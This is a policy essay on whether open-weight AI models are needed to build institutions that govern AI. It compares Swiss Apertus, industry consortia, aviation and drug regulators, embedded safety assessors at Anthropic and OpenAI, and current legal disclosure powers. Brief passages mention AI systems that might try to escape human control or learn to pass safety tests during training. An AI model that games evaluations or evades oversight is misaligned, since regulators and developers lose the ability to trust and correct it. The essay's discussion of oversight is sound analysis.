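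Access to the supercomputer shows how a public gatekeeper works. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the initiative awarded 8.5 million GPU-hours in its third call for large projects. Under the conditions it lists, a team seeking a large grant must include someone from the group of federal institutions to which the two universities belong, and must produce work it can share openly. These are reasonable rules for research, but a cantonal health inspector who wanted to test a hospital's model would first have to find an academic partner.

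Public use of Apertus has depended on other organisations. The Public AI Inference Utility (2025), the kind of service Tan and colleagues want, launched on the same day as the first Apertus model to give people around the world access to it. A year later, the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. Anchisi (2026) reports in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that this gave the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. Before that, they had published everything about how they built the model but had little direct information about how people used it.

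Even the developers find it hard to check what other companies do with their model. Xu and colleagues measured how quickly five companies and their own service ran the 70-billion-parameter version. The slowest took more than twice as long as the fastest to give replies of the same length. The team could not compare answer quality, partly because several companies did not offer the type of connection that most of its tests need.

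*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus has had more than four million downloads and some real uses, but has weaknesses that limit its ability to compete. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, fairly concludes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that Switzerland had not achieved full control over its AI but had reduced its dependence on foreign models and built up local expertise. If Switzerland creates an AI regulator, the regulator will be able to hire people who have trained a large model, but Apertus does not give it any powers.

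The board's current grant ends in 2028. If nobody renews it, the models and training recipes will remain available, and another institution could continue the work. But the team might break up, and the last version would gradually fall behind. A public funder can lose interest just as a company can, although voters and legislators have some say in public funding.

### A consortium of companies

Nathan Lambert, who discussed open models with Ball, expects the money to come from industry. He argues in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* that companies able to sell their best models will eventually stop giving them away. Meta has already moved its focus away from Llama, and he doubts that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai can keep paying for ever more expensive training. Nvidia has the strongest reason to continue, because open models help it sell chips. But it might find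 itself competing with its biggest customers, lose the profits that pay for the work, or decide to keep its best models. Lambert concludes that only a group of companies can fund open models near the frontier in the long run.

Sharing the cost of a model among many members is attractive. If a model costs $2 billion, ten members would pay $200 million each and fifty would pay $40 million each. In return, they might influence decisions such as model size, or get early access to build tools. The plan depends on these benefits because a company that pays nothing can still download the finished model.

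The same arithmetic makes the group fragile. If three of the ten members left, the other seven would have to pay about $286 million each, and some of them might then leave too. Lambert instinctively expects the idea to fail, because training a good model takes a single vision and a consortium has to please everyone. One reader comments below the article that earlier attempts broke down over governance and the ownership of shared inventions. Another predicts that members would keep their best improvements to themselves, so the shared model would only be a starting point.

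If the consortium did work, it would be a lasting body that makes open models regulators and researchers could use. But the companies funding it would decide what to build and when to release it, and they would see each model before the public did. A safety agency would get a say only if it paid for a seat or a law gave it one. The consortium would also stop producing new models when the funding ran out.

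### Institutions that grew up after the software

The optimists' best reply is that all this evidence comes too early, since BLOOM is only four years old. Linus Torvalds released Linux, a free operating system, in 1991, but the Linux Foundation, which now supports it and many other projects, didn't take its present form until 2007. Anyone who had looked for a governing body in 1995 would have found volunteers and mailing lists, and might have concluded that open software does not produce institutions.

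Control can also move away from a company over time. Meta ran PyTorch, software that many developers use to train models, for more than five years before it handed the project to the Linux Foundation in 2022. Linåker and colleagues mention a similar move by RWKV, a language model that now belongs to a branch of the Linux Foundation, which they describe as a neutral steward under collective ownership. So the single-company projects in their study may not stay under one company's control.

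This is a good reason not to treat the present lack of institutions as permanent, but Linux had advantages that models lack. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* draws on the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who argued that large groups can produce things together when the work divides into small pieces that are easy to combine. A programmer with an ordinary computer can fix one fault in Linux and send in the repair, but nobody can improve a few thousand of a model's weights at home and send them back. Companies that rely on Linux also share the same code for decades, which gives them a reason to pay for its upkeep, whereas many users of open models switch to new ones within months.

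People also tend to remember the successes. Thousands of open software projects never acquired a foundation, and those that did usually had support from large companies that needed the software. Openness allowed those companies to cooperate, but they also needed a shared interest and money.

Developers of open models may be starting to organise in a similar way. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website reports a summit of open-source model builders in September 2026 on "Blueprints for Global Collaboration". If the summit leads to a foundation, the foundation could look after shared data, tools and perhaps models, as the Linux Foundation does for software. But the Linux Foundation has no power to stop a bank from running Linux carelessly or a criminal from using it to attack a hospital. Regulators and courts deal with those cases, and those institutions did not develop from Linux.

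## Whether openness is necessary

Most regulators of banks, hospitals and airlines oversee companies that keep much of their technology secret. This is some evidence against the other half of the claim, that institutions to govern AI cannot form without openness, even if openness alone is not enough.

"Openness" here can mean either publishing weights, which gives them to everyone, including competitors and criminals, or disclosing information to an authority, which may keep it confidential. An agency that can learn nothing about a product can't govern it well, so it is almost a truism that institutions need disclosure. The claim that they need published weights goes much further. Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* describes guidance from 2023 that distinguishes the two. The guidance asks every developer for "some form of openness", including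 developers that never release their weights.

### Aircraft

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States needs a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the design. The manufacturer must give the agency its drawings, calculations and test reports, and allow any inspection or flight test officials consider necessary. For flight software, it agrees on a plan with the agency and keeps records that link each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it.

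Unlike the agency, passengers can't examine this material. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) used aviation software as an example of a product whose safety customers can't judge, and expected the same to be true of complex AI models. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They recommended opening more of AI development to "appropriate oversight", a much narrower request than publication.

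The agency's power comes from federal law. An airliner can't enter service without a certificate, so manufacturers have to cooperate to sell their planes. This power grew out of industry lobbying and disasters, not openness. Aviation companies lobbied for the first federal law, in 1926, because fear of crashes was bad for business. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and 128 people died. After further collisions, Congress created the present agency in 1958.

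Confidential disclosure can fail badly. While the Federal Aviation Administration was assessing the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing employees misled its staff about a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down. The agency had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Two crashes then killed 346 people. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more to the agency and by tightening the agency's supervision of delegated work, but it did not require Boeing to publish its code.

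### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its animal and human trials, along with the drug's composition and manufacturing method. Inspectors can visit the factory. The law forbids FDA staff to reveal trade secrets they learn this way. As in aviation, the agency gets its information because the company can't sell the product without approval.

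Disasters did more to create these powers than they did in aviation. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed more than 100 people. No law required the company to test it for safety. Congress had been considering a stronger drug law since 1933 and passed one in 1938. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, later used that law to hold back thalidomide by repeatedly asking its American distributor for more data. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries, Congress also made companies prove that their drugs worked.

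Outsiders did play a part. The American Medical Association's laboratory found the poison in the elixir by analysing samples, without needing the company's help. A closed chatbot allows something similar, since anyone can ask it questions and record the answers. But an AI company can change or withdraw its model between tests, whereas the laboratory could keep its samples.

### Where the comparison fails

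These two regulators show that an institution can be built to govern secret technology and do it reasonably well. But AI differs in several ways that could make openness more important.

Drug reviewers have decades of agreed methods for running and judging trials. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may get good results only because it learned to pass the tests during training. Cotra therefore wants evidence about risk to be public, and worries that people are discussing how to audit companies before anyone knows what a good audit would measure.

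This is probably the best reason to think AI institutions need more openness than the FDA did. But it is a reason to publish evidence, only some of which would come from weights. An agency could also form without published evidence and then work to poor standards, as the FDA did for its first few decades.

Another difference is that universities train aeronautical engineers and pharmacologists in large numbers, while a few companies hold much of the knowledge of how to build the most advanced AI models. Open models give people outside those companies something to practise on. Governments could instead hire people from the companies or pay for training on closed models, but they would then depend more on the industry they oversee.

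AI also develops faster than drugs did. The United States passed its first federal drug law in 1906 but didn't require proof that drugs work until 1962, and we can't count on having 56 years to build an AI regulator.

An AI company can use a new model for its own research months before the public hears of it, whereas a new airliner carries no paying passengers before it is certified. This difference makes published weights less useful, because inspectors who wait for a release will miss those months even if the weights are later published.

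### Structured access

The main alternative to publishing a model is structured access, which Toby Shevlane named in *Structured Access* (2022). The term covers ordinary hosted services as well as the deeper access that some developers give to chosen outsiders, such as the secure interface that Casper and colleagues proposed for auditors. Shevlane's aim was to prevent dangerous uses while allowing safe ones. To do this, the developer has to limit what people do with the model and stop them from copying or modifying it to get around those limits.

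In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues accepted that publishing weights has real benefits. But they thought that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers could pursue many of the same aims by other means. Selected auditors could evaluate a model, and researchers could study it under agreed conditions. To spread control, companies could give the public a say in important decisions and share some of their profits.

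The case that other measures can replace openness is strong for evaluation but weaker for spreading control. A citizen panel that advises OpenAI has influence only while OpenAI chooses to listen, and a profit-sharing scheme needs someone to enforce it. Both seem to need the kind of institution that supporters of openness hope to build. This fits Elizabeth Seger's later view that the clearest case for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power.

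### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The two companies have since tried a much deeper form of structured access, in which assessors work on their premises. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help attackers. Outsiders would therefore see the withheld material in confidence and publish their conclusions.

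OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms come from 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Apollo statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

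| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, with no end date announced | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | About what Anthropic's own risk team has, minus customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model designs | A handful of models, selected safety tests and past training records; OpenAI decides on further requests | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and conversations with staff |
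| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI | Two reports; anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Redaction | Only categories fixed in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into them | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

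All three assessors can tell readers how redactions affected their work. OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors published them. This is normal practice for security flaws, but a company could also use it to postpone bad news.

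The other two OpenAI agreements differ in how independent they look. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, but he is glad OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors.

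### What the assessors have found

METR's earlier work shows that companies can reveal a lot without publishing weights. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Researchers relying on public releases could not have done this at the time.

A later project looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said AI was making this research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving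 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a speedup of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

The public can't check much of the reasoning. Under the terms of that project, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could describe many of the omissions but couldn't supply the missing evidence. Published weights would not have supplied it either, since they contain no record of how quickly a developer is working.

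METR has been willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In another review, which 春夏冬 describes, METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards.

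### Access that a company can withdraw

A company can withdraw voluntary access at any time. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before Anthropic announced the terms, concludes that METR is not. Gyges argues that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic socially, that an organisation of about 35 people can't keep track of one with thousands, and that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers a form of payment.

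METR's published criticism is some evidence against the charge that it would be too friendly, although a few frank reports don't prove that it would risk its access over a serious dispute. The objection that Anthropic could remove METR is harder to answer, because no law obliges Anthropic to let it stay, though a contract may give it some protection. Transluce and Apollo have even less security because their pilots expire, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027.

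A company can also keep the assessors but reduce what they see. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether OpenAI's models could act against users.

The obvious answer is to make access compulsory. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom American regulators place inside large banks. The law lets those examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't make them leave.

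Bank examiners don't have METR's right to publish. Their findings are normally confidential, which can hide a regulator's own mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Depositors could not see that the Federal Reserve knew about the problems but had not made the bank fix them. An AI regulator would be stronger than either METR or a bank examiner if it had both METR's right to publish and the examiner's right to stay.

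### Legal powers now in force

Some governments can already compel AI companies to disclose things. The powers below apply whether or not a company publishes its weights.

| Authority | What it can demand | Can it test the model? | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Documents and other information about general-purpose models | Yes, through a paid-style connection or other technical means, including source code | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
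| California, under SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | No | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Chinese regulators, under the 2023 generative AI rules | Explanations of training data, labelling rules and algorithms | They can require technical help with an inspection | An order to correct the problem or suspend the service |
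| US Federal Trade Commission | Written answers and records about a company's business | Not under this power | A court can enforce the order |

The European Commission's power is the closest to what aircraft and drug regulators have. The Commission can ask for documents and, if these don't settle whether a developer is following the rules, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU. Unlike the FDA, though, it doesn't approve each product before the public gets it, so its questions may come after a model's release.

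California's law requires less, but it also covers models that a company uses only internally, although the state has to rely on the company's own summary of the risks. A similar New York law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027 and sets up an office to oversee large developers. The Federal Trade Commission's power is older than AI and mainly serves consumer protection and competition. The commission used it in September 2025 to question seven companies about companion chatbots.

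Britain's AI Security Institute still has no equivalent power. *Beyond the Binary* notes that a US federal requirement to report on advanced models lasted about 15 months before President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. A president can revoke an executive order immediately, so rules that rest only on an executive order are not much more secure than a company's promise.

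Governments can sometimes get more by pressure than they could under these laws. According to SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, the negotiations that ended the June suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 left a US agency in charge of approving how strict the model's cybersecurity filters were, so Anthropic can no longer loosen them on its own. But there was no public standard for the filters to meet, so there was no obvious way to tell whether the agency had set them sensibly.

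The strong claim that openness is necessary is probably false, though this evidence doesn't quite refute it. The Commission's powers over these models don't depend on published weights, and aircraft and drug regulation developed without any equivalent. But the Commission has been able to enforce its AI rules on these models for only four months, so it is too early to call it an effective AI regulator. European lawmakers also wrote the AI Act when both open and closed models were available, and nobody can observe how they would have acted if every model had been closed.

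### What openness might still add

A weaker claim seems more plausible: some openness, or a credible threat of it, makes compulsory access easier to win and easier to check.

Suppose a European inspector asks to fine-tune a closed model to see whether it has a hidden ability, and the company replies that this would take six months and might damage its systems. An inspector who ran such a test last month on an open model of similar size can ask why it should take so long, while one who has never run one has little choice but to believe the company. Experience with open models could also help in a legislature, because it is harder to argue that outside testing is impossible if universities already do it.

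A law could create the threat by making developers choose between admitting inspectors and publishing. Most closed developers would presumably admit the inspectors. But a threat to publish the weights of the most dangerous models would not be believable, because the government would not want those weights made public either. A threat to publish test results, incident reports and safety plans would work better, because a government could publish them with much less risk.

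Public evidence also helps outsiders check the regulator, as it did with Roche's flu drug Tamiflu. Governments spent heavily on stockpiles, partly hoping the drug would prevent serious complications. Independent researchers sought the full trial reports for years before Roche released them in 2013. They found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, with no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Confidential review had worked to some extent, because the FDA had long required Roche to state on the label that no trial had shown the drug to prevent bacterial complications. But other public bodies had bought the drug without seeing the full evidence. The European Medicines Agency began publishing companies' trial reports for newly approved medicines in 2016, 21 years after it was founded.
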